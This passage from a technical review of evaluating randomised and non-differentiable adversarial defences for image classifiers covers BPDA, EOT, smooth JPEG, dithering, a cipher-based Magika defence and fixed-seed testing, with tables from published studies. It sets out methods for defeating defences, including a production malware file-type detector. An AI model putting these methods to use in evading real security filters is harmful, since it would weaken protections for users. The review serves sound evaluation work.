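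In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT, whose code and weights are not public, and attacked it with several kinds of gradient. They used 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and applied ten transforms to each. Every attack took 40 PGD steps with a budget of 16/255 and averaged over random draws. They also tested a version of BaRT limited to differentiable transforms.

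| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy of full BaRT | Accuracy with differentiable transforms only |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stand-ins for most transforms, identity for a few | 52% | 65% |
| Identity for every transform | 36% | 41% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, learned stand-ins elsewhere | 25% | 26% |

The last column is the cleaner comparison, because every transform in it has an exact gradient and only the attacker's choice of gradient varies. A tester who approximated the transforms with trained networks would have reported 65% robust accuracy for a defence whose robust accuracy is at most 26%. Even approximating them with the identity, which ignores what they do, gave a stronger attack than using the networks.

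Sitawarin and colleagues offer four possible explanations:

- **The networks see too little of the image.** Each output pixel depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while the images are 224 pixels wide. A crop followed by a resize can move content much further than that.
- **Training may have stopped at a poor solution.** A better imitation might exist even within the same network design.
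- **The networks met unfamiliar inputs.** They trained on untransformed images, but in the attack most of them received images that other transforms had already altered.
- **Errors pass down the chain.** The attack backpropagates through several transforms in a row, and one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

All the networks had reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, that still permits a typical error of nearly 0.1, which is more than the 0.063 by which the attacker could change each pixel. We also can't infer much about slopes from a low error. For example, rounding to tenths never differs from the identity by more than 0.05, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, while the identity's slope is 1.

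Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that future random-transform defences use only differentiable transforms, and that testers attack them with exact gradients. Differentiable defences, they add, are also easier to combine with adversarial training, which needs an attack at every training step. Their results give defenders some reason to follow this advice. Under the best gradient available, full BaRT did no better than the version limited to differentiable transforms, so the extra transforms had mostly made the defence harder to evaluate. Exact gradients alone don't guarantee a reliable test, since a stronger attack in the same paper cut another random-transform defence's accuracy to 6%.

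The recommendation rules out transforms because testers can't measure them well, but some of them might offer real protection. Sitawarin and colleagues leave non-differentiable defences to a separate line of research, which doesn't help a tester who has to assess one.

### No stand-in is best every time

Learned stand-ins can also give the strongest attack. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested image compression as a defence for ImageNet classifiers by attacking JPEG and several neural-network codecs (compression programs). One of its attacks used a U-Net, an image-to-image network, trained to imitate each codec.

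The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier after ten PGD steps with a budget of 4/255. ELIC and CRDR are differentiable neural codecs, and the table shows CRDR at the setting that produces the most realistic images. For JPEG, the first attack uses a smoothed version of the codec.

| Codec | No attack | Codec's own or smoothed gradient | Identity | Learned U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
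| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| CRDR | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Here the identity was the weakest of the three choices for every codec, whereas in BaRT it did better than the learned networks. A tester who used only the identity would have credited CRDR with 56% instead of 36%. The learned network did better than the smoothed gradient on JPEG but worse than the exact gradient on CRDR. The results may differ from BaRT's because each U-Net imitated a single codec and could combine information from distant parts of an image. If so, three of the four explanations for BaRT's poor gradients would not apply here.

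The stand-in that works best for one transform may not work best for another, so a tester should try several against a non-differentiable defence. Athalye and colleagues suggest combining the attacks image by image, counting an image as correctly classified only if none of them causes a misclassification. The resulting bound on accuracy is always at least as tight as the bound from the best single attack.

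Running the attack for more steps is a weaker safeguard. *PurSAMERE* uses the identity as a stand-in for the transform and runs the attack for 20 and 200 steps to make up for the approximate gradient. More steps help when its errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, but not when the approximate gradient points the wrong way every time.

An attack that needs no gradient provides an independent check. *DIGN* (2026) tests a defence that adds noise and then filters the image. It reports 75.8% accuracy under BPDA with the identity in place of the filter, and 75.7% under Square, which uses only the model's output scores. The similar accuracies make it less likely that substituting the identity alone explains the BPDA result, although both attacks could still be too weak.

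### Smooth versions of JPEG

Rounding is the only serious obstacle in JPEG, so an attacker can replace just that operation and keep the exact derivatives of the rest. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, included a differentiable approximation of JPEG in the model under attack. Their adversarial images, optimised for several compression levels at once, succeeded up to 691 times as often as a baseline attack against a model defended by JPEG. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the baseline must have succeeded on fewer than 0.15% of attempts in that comparison, so the ratio reflects how badly an attack can do when it ignores JPEG.

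Sitawarin and colleagues give the formula for Shin and Song's smooth rounding. Writing ⌊x⌉ for x rounded to the nearest whole number, it is

$$\lfloor x \rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor x \rceil + (x - \lfloor x \rceil)^3$$

For x = 5.2 this gives 5.008 instead of 5, with a slope of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. At 5.4, closer to the threshold of 5.5, the slope is 0.48, so the gradient is larger for values that a small change would move to the next level. The approximation still jumps from 5.125 to 5.875 at the threshold, but the attack can use the slope between jumps.

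Other smooth versions replace the cubic term with a Fourier series or a single sine wave. *MetaCloak-JPEG* instead applies the straight-through estimator inside the codec, with true rounding on the forward pass and a slope of 1 on the backward pass. It argues that this gives the optimiser information about which frequencies survive compression. Most of that information is lost on the backward pass, however, because multiplying by each divisor in decoding cancels the division in encoding, and the inverse frequency transform cancels the original one. For brightness, the codec's derivative is therefore that of the identity, apart from clipping. Information about which frequencies survive reaches the attack mainly through the forward pass, because the model's gradient is computed on the compressed image. The cubic version also carries some of it backwards, since a coefficient far from any rounding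 threshold gets a slope near zero.

### Attacking the smooth codec when the real one is deployed

A smooth codec used in both the forward and backward passes is a different transform from real JPEG. If a tester crafts and scores attacks on the smooth version, the result describes a defence that nobody has deployed. If the tester crafts attacks on the smooth version but scores them on the real one, some may fail only because the two codecs differ.

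Researchers have measured how far apart the outputs are:

- *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) built a codec with sine-wave rounding and compared it with libJPEG, a standard implementation. With true rounding the two gave equivalent results. With smooth rounding, the codec's output at quality 50 was about as good as the standard codec's at quality 80, so the smooth version removed much less detail than its setting implied.
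- *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) measured the average error of polynomial and Fourier rounding over 1,000 ImageNet images before choosing between them for its attack on photographs that social networks compress.
- *Differentiable JPEG* (2024) came closer to the reference codec than the best earlier approach by 3.47 decibels on average, and by as much as 9.51 decibels at strong compression. In terms of mean squared error, these figures correspond to factors of about 2.2 and 8.9.

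The last result suggests that earlier approximations were worst at strong compression, where JPEG discards the most detail and a tester would expect it to protect the model best.

*Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) measured how approximating JPEG affects attack success. Without any model of JPEG, its untargeted attack succeeded on 43.4% of images at the strongest compression tested. Optimising through an approximation of JPEG raised this only to 44.9%, and made the attack slightly worse at some milder settings. The images made this way also no longer fooled the model when the JPEG step was absent, so the approximation had clearly changed what the attack produced, but it wasn't accurate enough to help much against the real codec.

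Real JPEG is still not a sound defence. With a smoothed gradient and 400 PGD steps, Räber and colleagues reduced accuracy behind JPEG to 0.3% on 5,000 images at a budget of 4/255. The weak result from 2018 shows how a defence can look robust when an attack fails because of a poor approximation. BPDA avoids part of this problem by keeping the real codec in the forward pass. A tester who uses a smooth codec in both passes can at least run every finished image through the real one before counting successes.

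### Dithering in front of vision models

Defences without a usable gradient are still being proposed. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, May 2026) proposes protecting large vision models with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique. The dithering algorithm goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each colour value to one of K levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it hasn't yet reached. A slight change to one pixel can therefore alter how later pixels are rounded. The transform is deterministic, and the defence usually adds a fixed Gaussian blur afterwards.

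The experiments used three attacks, each with a budget of 3/255 and 50 steps: PGD, a version of the fast gradient sign method with momentum, and the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA). SIA averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the image to find changes that survive preprocessing. On a classification task, it reduced the accuracy of the undefended model, DINOv2, from 94.9% to 0.4%. With three-level dithering and blur, accuracy under SIA was 79.6%.

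These attacks did not account for the defence, so Belousov and colleagues also tested versions that quantise the image during the attack and use the straight-through estimator for the gradient. They tried five settings for the number of levels, quantising either at every step or at half the steps on average. The worst result for three-level dithering with blur was 77.3%, only about two points lower than before. The result for four-level dithering without blur fell further, from 55.4% to 45.9%.

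The small drop is weak evidence of robustness, because Belousov and colleagues tried neither a learned stand-in nor a gradient-free attack, and their adaptive attack was weak even against an undefended model. When it quantised the image at every step, that model's accuracy was 91.6%, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA. They attribute this to constant quantisation over-constraining the gradient.

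The adaptive attack also adds quantisation to the optimisation but, as the paper describes it, not blur. The results for blur alone also suggest that the attack left it out, because the adaptive SIA lowered accuracy only from 69.7% to 67.4% even though a fixed blur has an exact gradient. Dithering is designed to keep local average colours roughly unchanged, and blurring afterwards computes such averages, so the two together should behave much like blur alone. On unattacked images, blur alone and three-level dithering with blur both scored 90.8%. A natural next test would run the real dithering and blur in the forward pass, then use the blur's exact gradient and treat the dithering as the identity in the backward pass.

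### A cipher in front of a malware filter

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, use a non-differentiable transform for a more limited purpose. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attached file's type, then selects a malware scanner based on that type. An attacker with the public model could make Magika misidentify a file in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes.

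One defence encrypts the network's 1,536-byte input in blocks of 16 bytes and trains a private network on the result. The encryption is a single round of the standard cipher AES with a secret key. Keeping the key fixed makes the transform deterministic, but the cipher substitutes and mixes bytes in a way that leaves no usable gradient. Full AES would make the network too sensitive to tiny differences, and even a few more rounds reduced its accuracy on ordinary files.

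Nasr and colleagues tested this defence against transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an adversarial file on substitute models and sends it to the real model. The attacker knew the method but not the key, so the substitutes used other keys. Even when attacking 512 substitutes at once, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

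They state that an attacker with full access to the system, or a large enough budget for querying it, could still succeed. Someone with the key could run the cipher forwards and try different bytes, so the missing gradient would be only a limited obstacle. The protection against transfer depends on the key staying secret. The experiments test that claim directly, but they don't measure white-box robustness, which Belousov and colleagues set out to show for dithering.

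## What goes wrong when the transform is random?

When the transform is random, an attacker's gradient is exact only for one draw of the transform's settings, so an attack that follows it can still fail.

This example uses the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.2) again, with a budget of 0.1 per pixel and a model that computes the score 2z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.79. The defence leaves the image unchanged half the time and otherwise applies a blur that gives each pixel 0.7 of its own value and 0.3 of its neighbour's. It averages the scores over many random draws for each image and answers correctly if the average is above zero.

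| Gradient the attacker follows | Attacked image | Score without blur | Score with blur | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| One blurred draw: (1.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.16 | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| Average of both: (1.625, −0.125) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.015 |

An attacker who differentiates through one blurred draw darkens both pixels. This pushes the blurred score far below zero, but the average score stays positive, so the defence still classifies the image correctly. Brightening the second pixel works better because it lowers the unblurred score at a rate of 0.5 and raises the blurred score at only 0.25.

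### Averaging the gradient over draws

EOT makes the average loss the attacker's objective. Write T for the distribution from which the defence draws its transform t. The gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

where t₁ to tₙ are n random draws. The equality lets the attacker backpropagate through each draw as usual and average the results. If the defence has a finite number of settings, the average loss is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. For settings that vary continuously, such as an angle, the sum becomes an integral. The exchange still holds if the loss changes continuously with the pixels and at a bounded rate.

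Rounding breaks that condition. Suppose a defence adds noise drawn evenly from −0.05 to 0.05, then rounds to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5 on 80% of draws and 0.6 on 20%, which averages to 0.52. A pixel at 0.53 averages to 0.53, so the average output has a slope of 1. But the slope on each draw is zero, so averaging the slopes over many draws, as EOT does, still gives zero. An attack on this defence would therefore also need BPDA.

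The exchange also assumes that the pixels do not affect the odds of each draw. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomises the network instead of the input, violates this assumption because it drops neurons with probabilities that depend on their values. An average of ordinary gradients does not fully account for the pixels' effect on those probabilities. Athalye and colleagues still reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031 by averaging gradients over ten draws per step and fixing a numerical instability.

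### The average loss and the averaged prediction

Random defences differ in how many random draws they use and how they combine the results. Random resizing and padding uses a single draw. The random-cropping defence from Guo and colleagues takes a vote over 30 crops. BaRT also takes a vote, but Sitawarin and colleagues' version of it averages the class probabilities over 20 draws and chooses the class with the highest average.

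Standard EOT averages the losses. This suits a defence that makes one draw, because the attacker then wants a typical draw to go wrong. If the defence averages its class probabilities, the matching objective is the loss of the averaged prediction. Writing p for the model's class probabilities, the two objectives are

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(p(t(x)), y)\right] \quad \text{and} \quad L\left(\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[p(t(x))\right], y\right)$$

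They can rank the same changes differently. Suppose there are two classes and three equally likely draws, for which the probability of the correct class is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the attacker can make one of two changes.

| | Probabilities of the correct class | Average of the losses | Loss of the averaged prediction | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
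| Before the attack | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Change A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Change B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

Only change B makes the defence give a wrong answer, but standard EOT scores change A higher. The logarithm's magnitude grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the attack uses its budget on a draw that was already misclassified.

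### Variance, steps and cost

An average over a few draws is a noisy estimate of the true gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues write σ² for an upper limit on the variance, which is the average squared distance between one draw's gradient and the true one. They cite a result from optimisation theory that, for a suitable step size and a smooth, convex problem, the error after T steps is of order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

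If the transform is fixed, σ is zero and ten times as many steps cut the error to a tenth. With a random transform, the second term soon dominates, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps. The formula is only a guide to real attacks, because neural networks aren't convex and PGD uses only the gradient's signs.

Averaging n independent draws at each step divides σ by √n, which turns the second term into σ/√(nT). The product nT is the total number of gradient computations. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) uses this number to measure how much computation an attack needs. An attack with 1,000 steps and 30 draws per step requires 30,000 gradient computations per image. According to the formula, a tester with a fixed amount of computation gains nothing from taking more draws per step instead of more steps. More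 draws do have a practical advantage, because a computer with enough memory can process all the draws for one step in parallel, as the paper's appendix points out.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues proposed random resizing and padding in 2018. The resized image can be 299 to 330 pixels wide, and there are 12,528 possible combinations of size and padding position.

They tested the defence with three attacks: one on the classifier without the defence, one on a single fixed pattern, and one on a small set of fixed patterns. Even the strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images that the model had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible" and wrote that it might not converge.

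Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack using EOT, which reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031. The attack made the model give a randomly chosen wrong class for every image, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten runs.

They concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. A 299-pixel-wide image has 268,203 colour values to adjust, so there are many ways to fool the classifier under a handful of patterns by exploiting their details, such as exactly how each resize blends neighbouring pixels. The attack's loss covered only those patterns, so it did not penalise changes that failed under others. EOT draws new patterns at every step, so later steps keep strengthening a change that works for most patterns but do little to strengthen one that works for only a few.

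EOT doesn't need to cover all 12,528 patterns either. The precision of its average depends on how many draws the attacker takes and how much those draws differ, and hardly at all on how many patterns exist. Athalye and colleagues used 30 draws per step.

### A stronger attack on random transforms

Standard EOT can still fail badly. Sitawarin and colleagues built a BaRT-style defence from a pool of 33 kinds of transform, all differentiable or replaced by smooth versions. They tuned the transforms' settings to make the defence as robust as they could, then attacked it on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and Imagenette, with a budget of 16/255. They generated each adversarial image once and scored it ten times with fresh random numbers.

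| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Their attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, the choice of attack changes which defence looks more robust. An adversarially trained model without random transforms kept 37.1% accuracy in the same paper. A tester who used standard EOT would have rated the random defence nearly twice as robust as that model, when it was far less robust. On CIFAR-10, standard EOT came within four points of the stronger attack, so EOT performing well on one dataset does not show that it is strong enough on another.

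Their attack changes three things:

- **The loss** is the highest raw score among the wrong classes minus the raw score of the correct class, after averaging the raw scores over the draws. As long as the same wrong class stays ahead, this loss is linear, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker averages before or after computing it.
- **Skip-connection gradients** get more weight. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, and a skip connection carries that input forward unchanged. The attack halves the gradient through the correction and keeps the gradient through the skip connection. Gradients from different draws then agree more.
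- **Momentum** adds a fading total of earlier steps to each new one. The attack keeps six such totals, which fade at different speeds, and averages them.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested parts of the attack separately on Imagenette:

| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 71% |
| New loss and skip-connection gradients, no momentum | 51% |
| Momentum with the standard loss | 23% |
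| All three | 6% |

Momentum made the largest difference. In a separate comparison with 800 steps and ten draws per step, accuracy under attack was 65.1% with the cross-entropy loss of the averaged probabilities, 58.3% with the new loss, and 51.7% when skip-connection gradients were added.

A fourth change complicates the comparison with standard EOT. The defence applies its transforms in a random order, but every attack except the baseline used the same order for all the draws within a step, while still varying the transforms' settings. This change alone cut accuracy under EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 71% to 51% in the table comes from it and how much comes from the new loss and the skip connections. Using a single order biases each estimate, because it leaves out all the others, but the estimates vary less and the computation runs faster.

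### AutoAttack and the first wrong answer

AutoAttack barely affected the Imagenette model, although it is one of the strongest tests for fixed defences. This is partly because it usually stops working on an image after the first wrong answer. A deterministic model would repeat that answer, but a random model may have given it only because of an unlucky draw.

Suppose the model misclassifies a partly attacked image on 5% of runs. If AutoAttack checks the image 100 times, the chance of at least one wrong answer is over 99%. The attack stops at the first wrong answer and returns an image that the model still classifies correctly 95% of the time. Continuing would have raised the average loss and made the model misclassify the image more often.

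Sitawarin and colleagues also counted an image as misclassified if the model got it wrong at least once during the attack. That lowered the accuracy from 85.5% to 77.3%, still higher than under standard EOT. Early stopping therefore explains only part of AutoAttack's weakness here. AutoAttack's mode for random models, which uses two of its attacks with 20 draws each, did even worse. Accuracy on its images was 88.6% when they were scored with fresh random numbers, almost the same as with no attack.

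Counting unlucky draws as successes can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) studied a defence that cleans each image with 1,500 small random updates before classifying it. They define the defended model as the average of the raw class scores over all possible draws. This average is deterministic, but a tester can only estimate it. For many images, the predicted label changed from run to run when they averaged about ten draws, but was consistently correct with about 150. They recommend checking with enough draws before declaring an attack successful. Athalye and colleagues' rule, which requires ten wrong answers out of ten, guards against the same error.

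### Can PGD succeed without EOT?

Gao and colleagues repeated five published attacks that had used EOT, each against a different defence, but took only one draw per step. Two of the defences, random cropping and random resizing with padding, transform the input. The third is stochastic activation pruning. The fourth, k-winners-take-all, is deterministic, but its activation function is discontinuous, so the original attack averaged over random noise to smooth the gradient. The fifth detects adversarial examples by testing how the model's output changes under random noise.

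| Defence | Original attack: steps × draws | Attack without EOT: steps | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detection | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The original attacks had all succeeded on 100% of images. CleverHans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary of the same work, says that standard attacks perform well if they run for more iterations with a smaller learning rate (step size). In these five tests, only the attacks on the last two defences needed more steps than before. The attack on random cropping needed smaller steps but no more of them, and the attacks on random resizing and activation pruning kept the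 same step size and did not use more steps.

An attack on random resizing that the defence's proposers considered computationally impossible succeeded on every image with 200 gradient computations. It used at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, under 2%, yet its images also worked on new patterns. The proposers' own attack on a few fixed patterns failed, but this doesn't show that an attacker must average over many patterns at each step, because it is enough to keep drawing new ones.

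Gao and colleagues explain that PGD already averages over random draws of the transform across its steps, which they call an implicit expectation across iterations. The steps for a pixel add up when most draws push it in the same direction, and mostly cancel when the draws push it in different directions.

Taking one draw per step works less well when the draws differ more. Two attacks on a defence that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, each used 1,000 gradient computations per image to try to make the model give a particular wrong class. The attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps and ten draws per step, compared with 34.8% with 1,000 steps and one draw per step. At half that noise level, PGD without EOT performed well as long as it ran for more steps.

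### Why the two studies disagree about EOT

Sitawarin and colleagues found standard EOT far too weak, while Gao and colleagues found it mostly unnecessary. Much of the difference comes from how random the defences were. Random cropping or resizing changes an image much less than a random chain of noise, blurs, colour shifts and rotations. In their 2022 attack on random transforms, Sitawarin and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient's signs across random draws, on a scale where 1 means the signs match no more often than coin tosses. Under standard EOT it was 0.97, which implies that two draws give the same sign for only about 51.5% of colour values.

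The two studies also agree more than their main claims suggest. Momentum, the most effective part of the stronger attack, explicitly combines gradients from many steps, which Gao and colleagues say PGD does implicitly. If each step keeps 90% of the previous total, the total reflects roughly the last ten gradients. This can reduce the noise without extra draws.

Averaging over several draws and taking smaller steps can substitute for each other, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the attacker should raise a pixel by the full budget of 8/255, but a single draw gives the right sign only 54% of the time. With steps of 1/255, the pixel moves up and down and ends up, on average, only 3.4/255 above its original value. If the noise is bell-shaped, averaging ten draws per step gives the right sign about 62% of the time and raises that average to 6.5/255. Using single draws with steps a quarter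 as large raises it to 6.6/255, with a broadly similar number of gradient computations.

This leaves some doubt about EOT's 5.5-point advantage in the Gaussian noise test. Gao and colleagues plotted that test's results for step sizes of 2/255 and 4/255, which are large for a budget of 8/255. Smaller steps might have helped the single-draw attack more.

Averaging before taking the sign has one advantage that small steps can't reproduce. In the two-pixel example, the gradient for the second pixel is −0.5 without the blur and 0.25 with it. PGD with one draw per step keeps only the signs, so the steps on that pixel cancel over time. EOT averages the two values to −0.125 before taking the sign, which moves the pixel in the right direction.

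It makes sense for a tester to start with ordinary PGD, as Gao and colleagues recommend, because it may break the defence with little computation. A failed PGD attack is much weaker evidence about the defence than a successful one, and Gao and colleagues say that their results do not invalidate EOT for stronger evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that randomness rarely helps a defence unless it is used in a principled way.

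### How many draws are enough?

Testers often increase the number of draws until the result stops changing. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) proposes a defence that switches at random between parts of a network. It uses ten draws per step because more brought no significant gain.

A plateau like this can be misleading. With standard EOT and 200 steps, Sitawarin and colleagues measured accuracies of 74.8%, 74.5% and 76.1% for 5, 10 and 20 draws. A better attack reduced accuracy to 6%, but a tester who saw only the EOT results could easily have concluded that the defence's robust accuracy was about 75%. With the new loss, the same increase in draws lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 62.5%. Extra draws only give a more precise gradient of the attacker's chosen loss, which may not predict the defence's answers well.

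In other cases the result has not levelled off at all. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places four small trained filters in front of an image classifier and picks one at random for each run. It trains the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions, which makes the variance high by design. An attack on a single filter transfers poorly to the others. With the ViT-B/16 model, such attacks left accuracy at 71% to 77% when the defence used a different filter, compared with 80.5% on unaltered images.

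Their test of EOT on the same model shows how much the number of draws matters:

| Budget | 5 draws per step | 10 draws per step | 20 draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At the two larger budgets, increasing the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowered the measured accuracy by about 19 percentage points. At 8/255, this halved the measured accuracy. The increase from 10 to 20 draws alone lowered it by about six points at both budgets, so 20 may not be enough either.

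The main results use a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the settings for the combined BPDA and EOT attack specify only five random draws per step. For ViT-B/16, the paper reports 56.7% accuracy under EOT, 18 points above its figure for 20 draws, and 64.2% when the attack adds BPDA with the identity in place of the filters. BPDA weakened the attack because the filters are differentiable, so it replaced an exact gradient with an approximate one.

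With only four filters, the attacker doesn't need random draws. If the defence picks each filter with equal probability, five random draws miss at least one filter about 77% of the time. Running every filter once at each step gives the exact average gradient and takes four gradient computations, one fewer than the five-draw attack.

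## Can a random defence be tested by fixing its random numbers?

Fixing a random defence's random numbers fairly tests it against an attacker who knows those numbers. An attacker who doesn't know them may do worse, either because the randomness protects the model or because the attack method doesn't account for it well. In tests of diffusion purification, which cleans images with an image generator, attacks have been much less successful without the numbers, and researchers disagree about why.

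### How a seed fixes a transform

A computer usually produces random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A defence that uses the random numbers r in one run applies the transform t_r. If the tester resets the seed to the same value before every run, r stays the same and t_r is a deterministic transform.

Setting the seed once at the start of the program makes the whole experiment repeatable, but the defence still draws new numbers at each step of the attack. Resetting the seed too often changes the defence. If a defence adds noise in 100 stages and the code resets the seed before each one, all 100 stages add identical noise.

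Liu and Wei (2025) avoid both errors in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* by computing a separate seed for each image and each stage. They also attack one image at a time. In a larger batch, an image's noise may depend on its position, which changes if the attack program drops images it has already attacked successfully.

Using separate seeds also tests the defence on many random draws. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, reset the seed to the same value before every prediction, so one unusual draw could affect the results for every image. With a random crop, for example, a single seed might cut the main object out of many pictures.

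A fixed seed makes a transform deterministic but does not make it differentiable. With stochastic activation pruning, for example, a tiny change to the image can still switch a neuron on or off abruptly.

### Three accuracies for one defence

Suppose a defence picks transform A or transform B with equal chance each time it runs. Within the budget, one perturbation fools the model only behind A, another fools it only behind B, and none fools it behind both. The defence then has three different accuracies:

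- **Known draw.** The attacker knows which transform the defence will use and chooses the matching perturbation. Accuracy is 0%.
- **Unknown draw.** The attacker has to choose before the defence draws. Either perturbation succeeds half the time, so accuracy is 50%.
- **Averaged prediction.** The defence runs both transforms and averages the class probabilities. Accuracy depends on how confident the model is behind each transform.

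To see how the third can vary, suppose there are two classes, and each perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.3 behind one transform but leaves it at 0.9 behind the other. The average is 0.6, so the defence's accuracy is 100%. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.7 instead, the average is 0.375, so the accuracy is 0%.

None of these differences comes from a weak attack, because in each case the attacker makes the best possible choice. For a single image, write c_r(x′) = 1 if the model classifies the altered image x′ correctly under draw r, and 0 if it doesn't. The first two accuracies are

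$$\text{known} = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\min_{x'} c_r(x')\right] \qquad \text{unknown} = \min_{x'} \mathbb{E}_r\left[c_r(x')\right]$$

where x′ ranges over every image within the budget. The known-draw accuracy can never be the higher of the two, because an attacker who knows the draw can still use whichever perturbation works best without that knowledge. The accuracy of the averaged prediction can be higher or lower than either.

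A fixed-seed test measures known-draw accuracy, which is the accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence and also the random values it draws at scoring time. Most white-box tests of random defences assume the attacker doesn't know those values. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the known-draw setting "deterministic white-box" in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They consider it realistic if the attacker learns the seed or the initial state of the random number generator.

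The known-draw test also helps find faults in an attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a single fixed draw first, because an attack that fails even then is probably not working. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and check that the success rate starts to fall. They also ask testers to state what the attacker knows about the random numbers.

### Where fixing the seed changes little

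Lucas and colleagues built fixed-seed versions of three random defences and attacked both versions of each with PGD on CIFAR-10. The first defence was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The fixed and random versions were equally robust with about five or more copies, and the published defence uses 100.

The particular draw of noise matters less when the vote includes more noisy copies. If the model classifies 60% of noisy copies correctly and there are only two classes, a vote over five copies is wrong about 32% of the time. With 100 copies, this falls to about 2%. The close match at only five copies is a little surprising, since an attacker who knows all five noise patterns should have an advantage. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing gets its measured robustness from combining nearby predictions, not from the unpredictability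 of the noise.

The second defence adds noise to an image and then refines it with an energy-based model, a network that scores how plausible an image is. They describe the refinement as deterministic, so they only had to fix the initial noise. The fixed and random versions again had nearly identical robustness, whether the defence refined one, two or five noisy copies.

Equal results suggest that the random numbers added little measured robustness, but the attack could have been equally weak against both versions. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found this kind of weakness when testing a different energy-based defence, which uses 1,500 random updates and was proposed in *Stochastic Security*. After they retrained its energy model with a smooth activation function, BPDA at a budget of 8/255 left 44.14%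 accuracy on a single fresh draw, whereas an attack with exact gradients left 8.43%.

The second result also means that hiding the random draw can add at most 8.43 percentage points of accuracy under that budget, because known-draw accuracy can't be below zero.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. To purify an image, the defence adds noise and then runs the model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. The best-known defence of this kind is DiffPure. In the common DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model) variant, each denoising step also adds a little fresh noise.

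Liu and Wei found that changing the random noise produced about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as changing the perturbation. A gradient computed with one set of noise may therefore be of little use with the next set.

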